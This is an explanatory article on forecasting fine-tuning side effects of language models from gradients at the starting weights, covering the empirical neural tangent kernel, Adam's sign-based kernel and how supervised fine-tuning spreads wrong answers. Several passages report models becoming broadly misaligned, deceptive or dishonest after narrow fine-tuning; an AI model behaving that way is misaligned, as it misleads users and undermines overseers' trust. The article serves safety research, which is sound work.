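# Forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning from gradients at the starting weights

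## What is a fine-tuning side effect, and what would count as forecasting one?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a fairly small, chosen set of examples, usually to fit it for a task or change how it answers. The effects are rarely limited to those examples. A fine-tuning side effect is a change in the model's behaviour on inputs or answers that the fine-tuning data did not target. Researchers have begun to forecast side effects before training starts. One family of methods uses gradients, which describe how a model's outputs would respond to small changes in its parameters.

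*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model trained on a single text whose keyword was "vermilion", a bright red. Afterwards, the model gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. It had previously given different answers to these prompts, with high certainty.

The same thing happens with ordinary questions and answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested a model on answering factual questions from memory, and varied how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, its tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) rose linearly. Earlier work reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that one cause is that newly learned answer words become more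 likely even in unrelated contexts.

### How training changes an answer

A language model is a very large function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Given some text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three words could follow "The color of polluted water is", and that brown, green and vermilion have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These must add up to one, so the probability of vermilion can rise only if the probability of another word falls. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of the probability, here −2.41 for vermilion, because the log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

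The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the training target. In the commonest case it is the negative log-probability of the target answer, so it would be 2.41 if the target were vermilion. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and a gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it:

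$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Fine-tuning takes many such steps. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step that makes vermilion more likely after one text can also make it more likely after others. The next section gives the formula for the size of this effect.

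Models go through several stages of training:

- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given answers to given prompts.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method of this kind.
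- In reinforcement learning the model produces answers of its own, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

The starting weights are the model's weights when a given training stage begins. For preference training, these are normally the weights produced by SFT.

### What counts as a side effect

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect as an undesired and unexpected change outside the training domain. In one of its examples, training on code with security holes can make a model broadly misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive on unrelated prompts. In another, training on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The paper also cites a report by Anthropic that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty, which the company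 discovered only after deployment.

The definition at the start of this section is broader. It includes harmless effects and effects that someone who has read the data would expect. It also includes effects within the topics trained on, since training on one answer to a question shifts the probabilities of rival answers to it.

Fine-tuning on bird names had very different effects in different models. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the original experimenters found a broad nineteenth-century persona in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. These differences are a reason to forecast from the starting weights as well as the data.

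### The forecasting problem

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the problem generally. A forecaster receives a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a named failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It returns the probability that training would increase that failure mode. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and exceeds the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

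Gradient methods need a narrower target, because a gradient exists only for quantities that vary smoothly with the weights. The natural choice is the change in the log-probability of some answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \log \pi_{\theta_T}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

In this expression $\pi$ is the model's probability, $\theta_0$ the starting weights and $\theta_T$ the weights after training. The forecaster may use $\theta_0$, the training data and the training recipe, but not $\theta_T$. To measure a behaviour rather than a single answer, one can write two answers to each of many prompts, one showing the behaviour and one neutral, and track the average gap between their log-probabilities. Ye and colleagues use a measure of this kind as a stand-in for a judge's verdict on generated text. The measure and the verdict can differ, because log-probabilities can change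 without any visible change in what the model writes.

A forecast can succeed at three levels. The least demanding is predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The next is ranking which behaviours will change most, or which training examples will change a given behaviour most. The most demanding is predicting the size of the change.

Even the direction of a side effect is hard to predict. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers samples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, while a frontier language model reached 86% on the same datasets. Such percentages mean little without a baseline. In Chen and colleagues' test set, only about 22% of cases showed a real increase, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time.

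The direction of a side effect can also change during training. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) tracked rephrased versions of the training answers during SFT and found that they first became more likely and later less likely. A forecast of an increase would have been correct early in the run but could have been wrong by the end.

A common score for rankings is AUROC, the chance that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the effect occurred above one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best method of Chen and colleagues scored 0.801, using a language model to read the data and a simple statistical model to combine its ratings with other signals. Frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. The vermilion experiments suggest a predictor that takes less compute. Of all the quantities the experimenters measured before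 training, the keyword's probability had the most robust correlation with how far the word later spread, and the relation also held when they compared only ranks.

A method can forecast fairly well which test material will be most affected by fine-tuning and still fail to forecast which of two training sets will do more damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the first training step to forecast how far a margin in favour of misaligned answers would move in different clusters of test material. The forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the movement that followed, mostly because some clusters move easily whether the model is trained on insecure code or on the same code presented as educational. The question of interest was whether the insecure version would do more damage. The first step predicted that it would, but in freely generated text the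 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the educational controls.

Forecasting the size of a side effect may require different information from forecasting its direction. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied steering, which adds a learned vector to a model's internal activations and leaves its weights unchanged. Across 67 behaviours and three models, the size of the side effects depended mainly on which behaviour they steered, but they could forecast the direction from the model's representations before steering. Whether the same is true of fine-tuning is an open question, but the result is a good reason to score size and direction separately. For fine-tuning, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on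 the evaluation prompts, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict fine-grained alignment scores after it, which is closer to forecasting size than a yes-or-no prediction is.

### Forecasts and later explanations

People have learned most of what they know about side effects after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes one example. The company's models had started putting goblins and similar creatures into their answers, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward had unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit had spread from it to other modes.

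This explanation is convincing, and it was useful because it let OpenAI remove the faulty reward. But nobody had used the reward to predict goblins in other modes. A forecaster has to say before the run which resemblance between the training data and the model's other behaviour will matter. An analyst who already knows which behaviour changed can usually find some resemblance to the training data, and can ignore the many other resemblances that led to nothing.

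Automated tools can also detect side effects without forecasting them. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares a model before and after fine-tuning and detects side effects with up to 95% accuracy, without access to the fine-tuning data. The method needs the fine-tuned model, so it is detection in the sense used here, although the paper's subtitle includes the word "predicting".

A theory can explain a side effect or forecast it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer an explanation, which they call hypothetical, of why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. The calculation behind it needs only quantities that exist before an update, so it could in principle yield forecasts. To count as forecasting, the calculation must be fixed first and then checked on runs that played no part in choosing it. Chen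 and colleagues did this for their own method by fitting it on 12 weaker models and testing it on five stronger ones, with datasets that were not used in the fitting.

### Why it matters whether the model's features change

A gradient forecast is a first-order, or straight-line, approximation. It uses the gradients at the starting weights, which give how much each logit would change with a tiny change in each weight, and assumes the logits keep responding in the same proportion as the weights move further. Its central quantity is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the model's logits on two inputs. If the entries are large, the logits on the two inputs depend on the same weights in related ways, so a training step on one input will change the logits on the other.

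In the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime, the weights change during training but the eNTK stays nearly constant. Any two inputs therefore remain about as similar, as measured by the eNTK, as they were at the start. This makes it possible to use similarities computed before the first step to add up the effects of thousands of steps without running them.

The alternative is feature change, in which training alters the model's internal representations and therefore the similarities between gradients. For example, a prompt about Python code and a prompt about medicine might have gradients that overlap little at the start. If training on bad code builds up a general representation of careless advice, those gradients may come to overlap a great deal, and a table computed from the starting weights would not include that change. A forecast based on the table could be right about the first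 hundred steps but badly wrong about the finished model.

Ren adopts a weaker assumption that lies between these, which is that the kernel may change but the ranking of which inputs influence which stays fairly stable. He checked this on a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The first 30 or so passes through the data were messy. After that, the kernel's overall size still changed a lot, but the ranking held up reasonably well, with "4" and "9" closely linked throughout. A stable ranking would support forecasts of which behaviours change most, but forecasting how much they change requires the kernel itself to stay fixed or change in some known way. The assumption also needs to be checked again in language models, which are very different from a digit classifier.

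### Where the approach comes from

Ren describes his framework as a local extension of the influence functions that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Their method traces a trained model's prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. Forecasting instead starts with an example and estimates how training on it will change predictions on other inputs. The kernel comes from work by Jacot and colleagues in 2018, which treats a network's training through repeated first-order approximations. Ren notes that the kernel is known to capture feature learning poorly in networks of finite width.

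Ren, Guo and Sutherland brought the two together in 2022, for image classifiers. Ren had earlier been simulating how artificial languages evolve between neural networks, and had found that classical theories of generalisation did not describe what he saw. He therefore turned to the smaller question of how learning one example changes a model's prediction on another. He and his co-authors split the answer into factors, one of which is the eNTK. Ren and Sutherland then extended the calculation to fine-tuning language models, under the name "learning dynamics". Ren considers this application preliminary, and the models in his experiments have at most about 3 billion weights, far fewer than the systems in which companies have met their most awkward side effects.

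## How is the effect of one update on another answer calculated?

Ren derives a formula for how one gradient step on a training example changes the model's predictions on a test input. The formula multiplies three factors: the model's error on the training example, the similarity between the training and test inputs, and a correction for the model's current prediction on the test input.

### The derivation

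Let $x_u$ be the training prompt, $y_u$ its target answer and $x_o$ the test prompt. Assume for now that every answer is a single token. The model's output on $x_o$ is then a list of $V$ probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. The aim is to find how much one update on $x_u$ and $y_u$ changes the logarithm of each probability.

The calculation begins with the straight-line approximation, written as a first-order Taylor expansion:

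$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(x_o)\,(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t) + O\!\left(\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|^2\right)$$

The last term, the remainder, is everything the straight line leaves out. As the distance the weights move gets smaller, the remainder shrinks with the square of that distance.

The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits $z$, so the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

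$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(x_o) = \nabla_z \log \pi(x_o)\;\nabla_\theta z(x_o)$$

The same rule applies to the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training example. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the step is

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t = -\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta z(x_u)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x_u,y_u)$$

Putting these two expressions into the expansion gives the formula:

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) = -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

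It is easiest to read from right to left, because the push comes from the training example.

The residual $\mathcal{G} = \nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x_u,y_u)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. In SFT it equals the predicted probabilities minus a target vector, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, that answer's entry is −0.8, and the minus sign at the front of the formula turns this into an upward push. If the probability is 0.99, the entry is only −0.01 and the step has little effect anywhere. The same formula covers preference training, which also pushes some answers down.

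The eNTK, $\mathcal{K} = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\big(\nabla_\theta z(x_u)\big)^{\top}$, converts the push on the training input's logits into a change in the test input's logits. It has a row for each logit on the test input and a column for each logit on the training input. In Ren's example with handwritten digits, one large step on an image of a 4 raised the probability that the network gave to the incorrect label "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly changed its prediction for an image of a 0.

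The matrix $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\,\pi(x_o)^{\top}$ converts changes in the test input's logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, from each logit's change. Under the softmax, raising all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. An answer that is already very likely gains little when its logit rises, because its own rise makes up most of the average.

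### A worked example

Take three possible answers, A, B and C. On the training input the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the target is A. On the test input it gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so it strongly favours B. The learning rate is 1. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be 0.6 times the identity matrix, so that each logit on the test input responds only to the push on the same logit of the training input, at 0.6 of its strength. The residual and the movement of the test logits are then

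$$\mathcal{G} = (0.2,\,0.4,\,0.4) - (1,\,0,\,0) = (-0.8,\;0.4,\;0.4)$$

$$\Delta z(x_o) = -1 \times 0.6 \times \mathcal{G} = (0.48,\;-0.24,\;-0.24)$$

The weighted average of these movements is $0.1 \times 0.48 - 0.8 \times 0.24 - 0.1 \times 0.24 = -0.168$. Subtracting it from each movement gives a forecast change in log-probability of 0.648 for A and −0.072 for each of the others.

Applying the softmax to the moved logits gives the exact change. The log-probability of A rises by about 0.620, which takes its probability from 0.10 to 0.19. The probability of B falls from 0.80 to 0.72, so B is still the most likely answer.

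The result depends heavily on the test probabilities. If the model had given A a probability of 0.8 on the test input and the other two 0.1 each, the same change in the logits would have produced a forecast of only 0.144.

Halving the learning rate cuts the error to less than a quarter:

| Learning rate | Forecast change in log p(A) | Exact change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.620 | 0.028 |
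| 0.5 | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.006 |

In this example the logits move in a straight line, so all of the error comes from the softmax. The forecast is too high by the same 0.028 for every answer. That matters little for A, but for B the forecast is −0.072 and the exact change is −0.100. For small steps the error is about half the variance of the logit movements, weighted by the test probabilities, so it is roughly proportional to the square of the learning rate.

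In a real network the logits also change nonlinearly with the weights, which adds a second error. Ren argues that both errors are negligible when the learning rate is small. The residual is bounded because it is a difference between two probability distributions, and engineers commonly clip gradients to limit their size. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives similar reasons for ignoring the remainder in reinforcement learning.

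These arguments are sound for a single step, but fine-tuning takes many. Taking twice as many steps of half the size roughly halves the accumulated remainder, provided that the forecaster recalculates all three factors at every step. A forecaster working from the initial weights can update $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ using the probabilities forecast so far, but updating $\mathcal{K}$ requires new gradients from the partly trained model. Without them, the forecast has a further error from feature change, which smaller steps do not remove. Ren acknowledges that higher-order terms can become important over a long run.

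### The two parts of the eNTK

The 0.6 in the example is a similarity between features. A language model's last layer takes a feature vector $\phi(x)$, which the earlier layers have computed from the text, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits. Suppose that training changes only $W$. One step then changes it by $-\eta\,\mathcal{G}\,\phi(x_u)^{\top}$, and the test logits move by

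$$\Delta z(x_o) = -\eta\,\langle \phi(x_o), \phi(x_u)\rangle\,\mathcal{G}$$

In this case the eNTK is just the inner product of the two feature vectors, multiplied by the identity matrix.

Fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers as well. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, show that the eNTK is then a sum of two parts. Leaving out a constant that comes from the bias term in their classifiers, it is

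$$\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u) = \langle \phi(x_o), \phi(x_u)\rangle\, I \;+\; W\,\frac{\partial \phi(x_o)}{\partial \theta_\phi}\left(\frac{\partial \phi(x_u)}{\partial \theta_\phi}\right)^{\!\top} W^{\top}$$

where $\theta_\phi$ stands for the weights below the last layer. Tomihari applies the same split to language models token by token, and calls the two terms the representation component and the gradient component.

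The representation part scales the push from the training example by the same factor for every answer, and reverses it if the inner product is negative, but it cannot turn a push towards A into a push towards B. Tomihari proves that if the inner product is positive, this part raises the trained token most, whatever the test prompt. He also measured the cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one) between the features of different samples. It averaged 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open-weight models, and the lowest values were 0.247 and 0.042. If no pair of inputs has a negative similarity, the representation part alone will make a newly trained word somewhat more likely almost everywhere.

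The gradient part can link different answers. Suppose that in the example its entries connecting A with B are 0.5 and the rest are zero. The test logits then move by 0.28, 0.16 and −0.24 instead of 0.48, −0.24 and −0.24, and the forecast for B changes from −0.072 to +0.028. B would become more likely on the test prompt even though the training step pushed it down on the training prompt, so a calculation using only final features would give the wrong direction for B.

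The balance between the two parts depends on the size of $W$, which appears twice in the gradient part and not at all in the representation part. Doubling $W$ makes the gradient part four times as large if the rest stays the same. Tomihari and Sato use this to explain a method that trains the last layer alone before training the whole model. The first stage enlarges $W$, so the second can produce the same change in the logits with less change to the features. The first stage also leaves smaller residuals, which further reduces the change to the features. This suggests that two runs with the same data could differ in how long a forecast from the starting weights stays valid.

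### From one token to a whole answer

Most answers have many tokens, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. When a model generates its own text, an update that changes one word could therefore change the context for all the later ones. Ordinary SFT keeps this effect out of the calculation through teacher forcing and the causal mask. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the dataset's preceding tokens, even if it would have written something else. The causal mask stops each position from using later tokens, so the model can make valid predictions at every position in one pass over the text.

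Each position is then a single-token prediction with a fixed input, and the earlier formula applies. Ren and Sutherland use such a step-wise decomposition to study how influence builds up among different possible answers. Write $\chi_u$ for the training prompt together with its answer, which has $L$ tokens, and $\chi_o$ for the test prompt together with the answer of interest. In Ren's version, the change at position $m$ of the test answer is

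$$\big[\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o)\big]_m = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[\mathcal{A}(\chi_o)\big]_m\,\big[\mathcal{K}(\chi_o,\chi_u)\big]_{m,l}\,\big[\mathcal{G}(\chi_u)\big]_l + O(\eta^2)$$

Each token of the training answer has its own residual, and a separate block of the eNTK links it to each token of the test answer. With 20 training tokens and 30 test tokens, there are 600 blocks. At each position in the test answer, the formula gives a change in log-probability for every token in the vocabulary. The forecast change in the whole answer's log-probability is the sum of the changes for the tokens that actually appear in it.

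Because the answer is now part of the input, the two prompts can be the same. The calculation can therefore estimate how training on one answer to a question changes the probability of a paraphrase, a rival answer or a string of nonsense. The wording of these answers affects the similarity, whereas the single-token version treats them only as labels.

The formula applies to texts chosen in advance. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so Ren tracks 14 types of response, such as rephrasings, rejected answers and answers to other questions. The calculation will not show probability moving to a type of answer outside this list.

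### Making the calculation affordable

Calculating the full eNTK directly is impractical for a large model. If a model has 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the gradients of all its logits at one position contain 700 trillion numbers. Several shortcuts exist, and they discard different information.

The simplest is to ask about one answer at a time. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, use a formula from earlier work on tracing the influence of training examples:

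$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(x_o,y_o) \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_o,y_o),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_u,y_u)\big\rangle$$

Here $y_o$ is the test answer. For a given answer, this is the same forecast as before, with no further approximation. In the worked example, the residual on the test input with A as the answer is (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1). Its inner product with the training residual is 1.08, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.648. The loss is therefore forecast to fall by 0.648, which means the log-probability rises by the same amount. Automatic differentiation computes each of the two gradients in one backward pass, without constructing the eNTK. However, each new test answer needs its own gradient, and a single total does not show which tokens were responsible.

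Storing the gradients is also difficult because each has as many entries as the model has weights. Xia and colleagues shrink them in two stages. They first use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called an adapter. For Llama-2-7B, the adapter's gradient is less than 2% of the size of the full one. They then multiply this smaller gradient by a matrix of random ones and minus ones, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving inner products. The typical error in a cosine similarity is around 0.01, so the method can detect strong similarities but not very faint ones. It could therefore miss a side effect that comes from thousands of examples, each with a tiny influence.

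Adapter-only gradients are exact if the run will train only an adapter, and an approximation if it will train all the weights. There is some reason to expect the approximation to be good. LoRA normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero and the other random, so its gradient at the start is a random compression of the gradient for the original weight matrix. Tomihari and Sato also argue that LoRA approximates full fine-tuning in a linear model.

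Xia and colleagues also replace the inner product with cosine similarity. They average the loss over the tokens of an answer, and longer answers tend to have smaller gradients, so the plain inner product favoured short training examples and led to worse selections. Cosine similarity is a sensible correction for choosing data, but it discards the gradient's magnitude, which is needed to forecast the size of a change.

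Keeping only the representation part of the eNTK takes less compute. This part requires only the final features of each input, which the model produces in an ordinary forward pass, so it needs no gradients. But leaving out the gradient part removes all the links between different answers, and Tomihari argues that the gradient part is the more expressive of the two.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, take a middle course. They estimate a small block of the eNTK as follows:

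1. They select the most likely next tokens after each of the two prompts.
2. For one of the tokens selected on the training prompt, they compute the gradient of its logit, using only the last few layers and the output layer.
3. They move the weights a tiny distance along this gradient, then the same distance the opposite way, and run the test prompt both times. The difference between the two sets of logits, divided by the total distance, gives one column of the eNTK.
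4. They repeat this for each selected token on the training prompt.

To summarise the block in one number, Lu and colleagues take its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and divide it by the same quantity for the test prompt compared with itself. The result is easy to compare across prompts and can show that two prompts are strongly linked, but it has no sign, so it can't show which answers will gain. In the worked example, a similarity of −0.6 would give the same norm as 0.6, although the forecast for A would change from a rise of 0.648 to a fall of 0.648.

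Lu and colleagues also consider only the first token of each answer, citing evidence that it largely determines whether a model will refuse. This seems reasonable for refusals, which tend to open with a few stock phrases, but it would miss a false date in the middle of a paragraph.

Another way to save computing is to take the gradients from a smaller model. Xia and colleagues found that data chosen with a small model's gradients also worked well for larger models and for models from other families. This is encouraging, but forecasting a particular side effect is a stricter test than choosing useful data. The bird-name experiments described earlier also show that the same data can affect different models very differently.

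### Why Adam needs a different similarity

All the formulas so far assume plain gradient descent, in which the change in the weights is proportional to the gradient. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient separately for each weight:

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division is done separately for each weight. At the first step the averages contain only the current gradient, so the fraction is close to +1 or −1 for every weight. All the weights therefore move about the same distance, whether their gradients are large or small.

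Using Adam instead of plain gradient descent can reverse the forecast. Consider a model with two weights, where the gradient of the training loss is (3, −0.1) and that of the test loss is (1, 2). Their inner product is 2.8, so plain gradient descent lowers the test loss. Adam's first step uses the signs of the training gradient, (1, −1), whose inner product with the test gradient is −1, so the test loss rises. This happens because Adam moves both weights equally far, even though the second weight barely affects the training loss and affects the test loss more than the first does.

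The forecast should therefore compare the test gradient with the update that Adam would actually make. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derive the appropriate kernel for the early part of training. For a model with a single output $f$, it is

$$\mathcal{K}_{\text{sign}}(x_o,x_u) = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_o),\; \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta f(x_u)\big)\big\rangle$$

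This similarity is not symmetric, so the effect of training on one example and testing on another can differ from the reverse even when the residuals and probabilities match. Only the sign of the residual affects the update, not its size. A training example that the model already answers almost perfectly can therefore have as large an effect, when trained on alone, as one that it gets badly wrong. The effect of a batch is also not the average of its examples' separate effects, as it is under plain gradient descent. The sign rule is applied after the examples are combined into one gradient, so the sign of each entry depends on all of them.

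Malladi and colleagues report that fine-tuning with signs alone performed about as well as fine-tuning with Adam, as evidence that the sign rule is a fair model of Adam. The rule applies only early in training at a small learning rate, when the gradients in Adam's running averages are still similar to one another. Later, each update depends on the whole history of gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam's later stages in general when batches are large.

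Xia and colleagues measure Adam's running averages by training an adapter for four epochs on a random 5% of the data, saving the model and the averages along the way. For each training example, they then calculate the update Adam would make at each saved point. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) calls this update a preconditioned gradient, meaning one that Adam's stored averages have rescaled. An example's score is the sum of the cosine similarities between its updates and the test gradients, weighted by the learning rate at each point.

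Skipping the warm-up run gave worse selections, but including it means that the scores depend on gradients from a model that has already trained on some of the data, not on the starting weights alone. A forecast made before any training has no gradient history, and for the first few steps the sign-based kernel matches Adam better. Assuming plain gradient descent would be simpler, but few real runs are likely to use it, since Xia and colleagues found that it significantly hurt performance in instruction tuning.

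## Why can supervised fine-tuning on one question spread wrong answers to others?

If two questions have similar gradients, SFT on one could lead the model to answer the other with phrases or facts from the first question's answer. Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect by tracking many possible answers to the same prompts during a training run.

### Tracking rival answers

The experiments used six small open-weight models, four from the Pythia family (410 million to 2.8 billion weights) and two from the Qwen1.5 family (0.5 and 1.8 billion). Each training set had 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two public datasets that pair each prompt with a preferred answer and a less preferred one. Supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred answers.

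They then picked 500 of the training prompts and prepared 14 types of text to follow each one. For example, if the prompt is "How do you cheat in poker?" and the training answer is "What do you mean by cheating?", a rephrasing might be "Could you clarify what you mean by cheating?" Other types included the less preferred answer, the training answer to a different question, a random sentence from ChatGPT, and the training answer with its words shuffled. They recorded the log-probability of each text throughout training and averaged it over the 500 prompts.

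| Text placed after the prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Its own training answer | Rises throughout |
| A rephrasing of that answer | Rises, then falls |
| A preferred answer from the test set | Rises, then falls |
| The training answer with its words shuffled | Falls steadily |
| The training answer to a different question | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the prompt's own answer |

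Ren reports that the trends were quite consistent across the models. The last row is surprising because an answer to the wrong question makes no sense after the prompt, so one would not expect training to favour it.

### Why some answers rise and then fall

Ren explains the curves by two forces. Training on an answer pulls up the probability of similar texts, by an amount that depends on the eNTK. Because probabilities must add up to one, it also pushes down the probability of every other text. Shuffled text has little similarity to the training answer, so only the push affects it. The pull on a rephrasing is strong at first. As the model becomes confident in the training answer, the residual shrinks and the pull weakens, until the push is stronger.

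This can't be the whole explanation. The pull and the push both come from the residual, so if the residual halved, both forces would halve and the rephrasing would keep rising at half the speed. The curve can turn only if the balance between them changes.

A rephrasing's log-probability can rise and then fall because the residuals of different tokens can shrink at different rates. Suppose that at each step, the words a rephrasing shares with the training answer raise its log-probability by 0.5 times their residual, while the words that differ lower it by 0.3 times theirs. With both residuals at 0.8, the rephrasing gains 0.16 per step. If the model learns the shared words first, the residuals might fall to 0.1 and 0.4, and the rephrasing would then lose 0.07 per step. The similarities, 0.5 and 0.3, have not changed, so a forecaster who kept updating the residuals could in principle predict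 the reversal from the starting weights. But a change in the eNTK during training could produce the same curve, and averages over 500 prompts cannot distinguish the two causes.

Ren also compared the test-set answers with the random ChatGPT sentences. The test-set answers are more like the training answers because they respond to someone and tend to sound helpful. If the push is about equally strong for both, the test-set answers should start to fall later than the random sentences, and the results supported this.

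### Two pulls on another question's answer

Ren attributes the last row of the table to training raising the probability of the misplaced answer twice. The prompt is question A, and the misplaced text is the training answer to question B. Training on A with its own answer slightly raises the probability of giving B's answer to A, because the two answers are similar. Training on B with its answer raises that probability again, and this second increase is larger when the questions are similar.

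The test-set answers are a rough control. They are also well-written answers that don't fit the prompt, but the model never trains on them, so they get only the first pull. Their probability rose and then fell, while the probability of the training-set answers kept rising. This is fairly good evidence that training on B changes the probabilities the model assigns to answers to A.

Ren gives an example in which a user asks a model for a Python function that calculates the F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy, using the scikit-learn library. The model writes code that imports `fscore` from the library's metrics module. No such function exists, but people write "fscore" when they discuss the module informally on forums.

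Suppose question A is the coding request and question B is a forum question about F1 scores. Training on correct code for A makes the model more likely to import something from the metrics module. Training on the forum answer to B makes it more likely to write "fscore" after a mention of that module. If the gradients for A and B overlap, the second change carries over to A, and the model writes a correctly formed line of code with a name that does not exist.

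Ren takes the example from work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trace this type of hallucination to pretraining data, where the model has seen either a false statement or a true one that is misleading out of context. The example therefore does not show that SFT causes such errors. Ren suggests that a more explicit prompt, such as one that distinguishes executable code from casual discussion, might reduce these mistakes, but he draws no firm conclusions about remedies.

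### Do rising log-probabilities mean more false statements?

The experiment measured log-probabilities, not how often the models said something false. A rise in the first doesn't guarantee a rise in the second, because teacher forcing always supplies the answer's preceding words. Suppose a misplaced answer has 30 tokens. If training lowers the log-probability of the first token by 2 and raises that of each of the other 29 by 0.2, the total rises by 3.8, but the model is only about 14% as likely as before to begin the answer. This is a concern for answers from other questions because, after the first few words, the model is mostly continuing text it was trained on.

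An answer to the wrong question is also not necessarily false, and Ren limits his hypothetical explanation to one type of hallucination.

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), expert evaluators examined 1,000 randomly chosen hallucinated phrases generated by models trained with SFT. On average, they judged 87% to be causally related to the fine-tuning data. This makes it more plausible that models borrow wrong material from their training examples. But the evaluators were explaining errors that had already happened, not predicting them. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to quantify how much the similarity between concepts contributes.

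For SFT, Ren did not measure gradient similarity before training or compare it with how far wrong answers spread. He inferred the similarities from how the texts read, which can be misleading because two texts from the same language model can have very similar gradients even when their meanings are unrelated. The closest existing test comes from research on teaching models new facts, and it uses the similarity of internal representations instead of gradients.

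### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* linked learning new facts to hallucination. It concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

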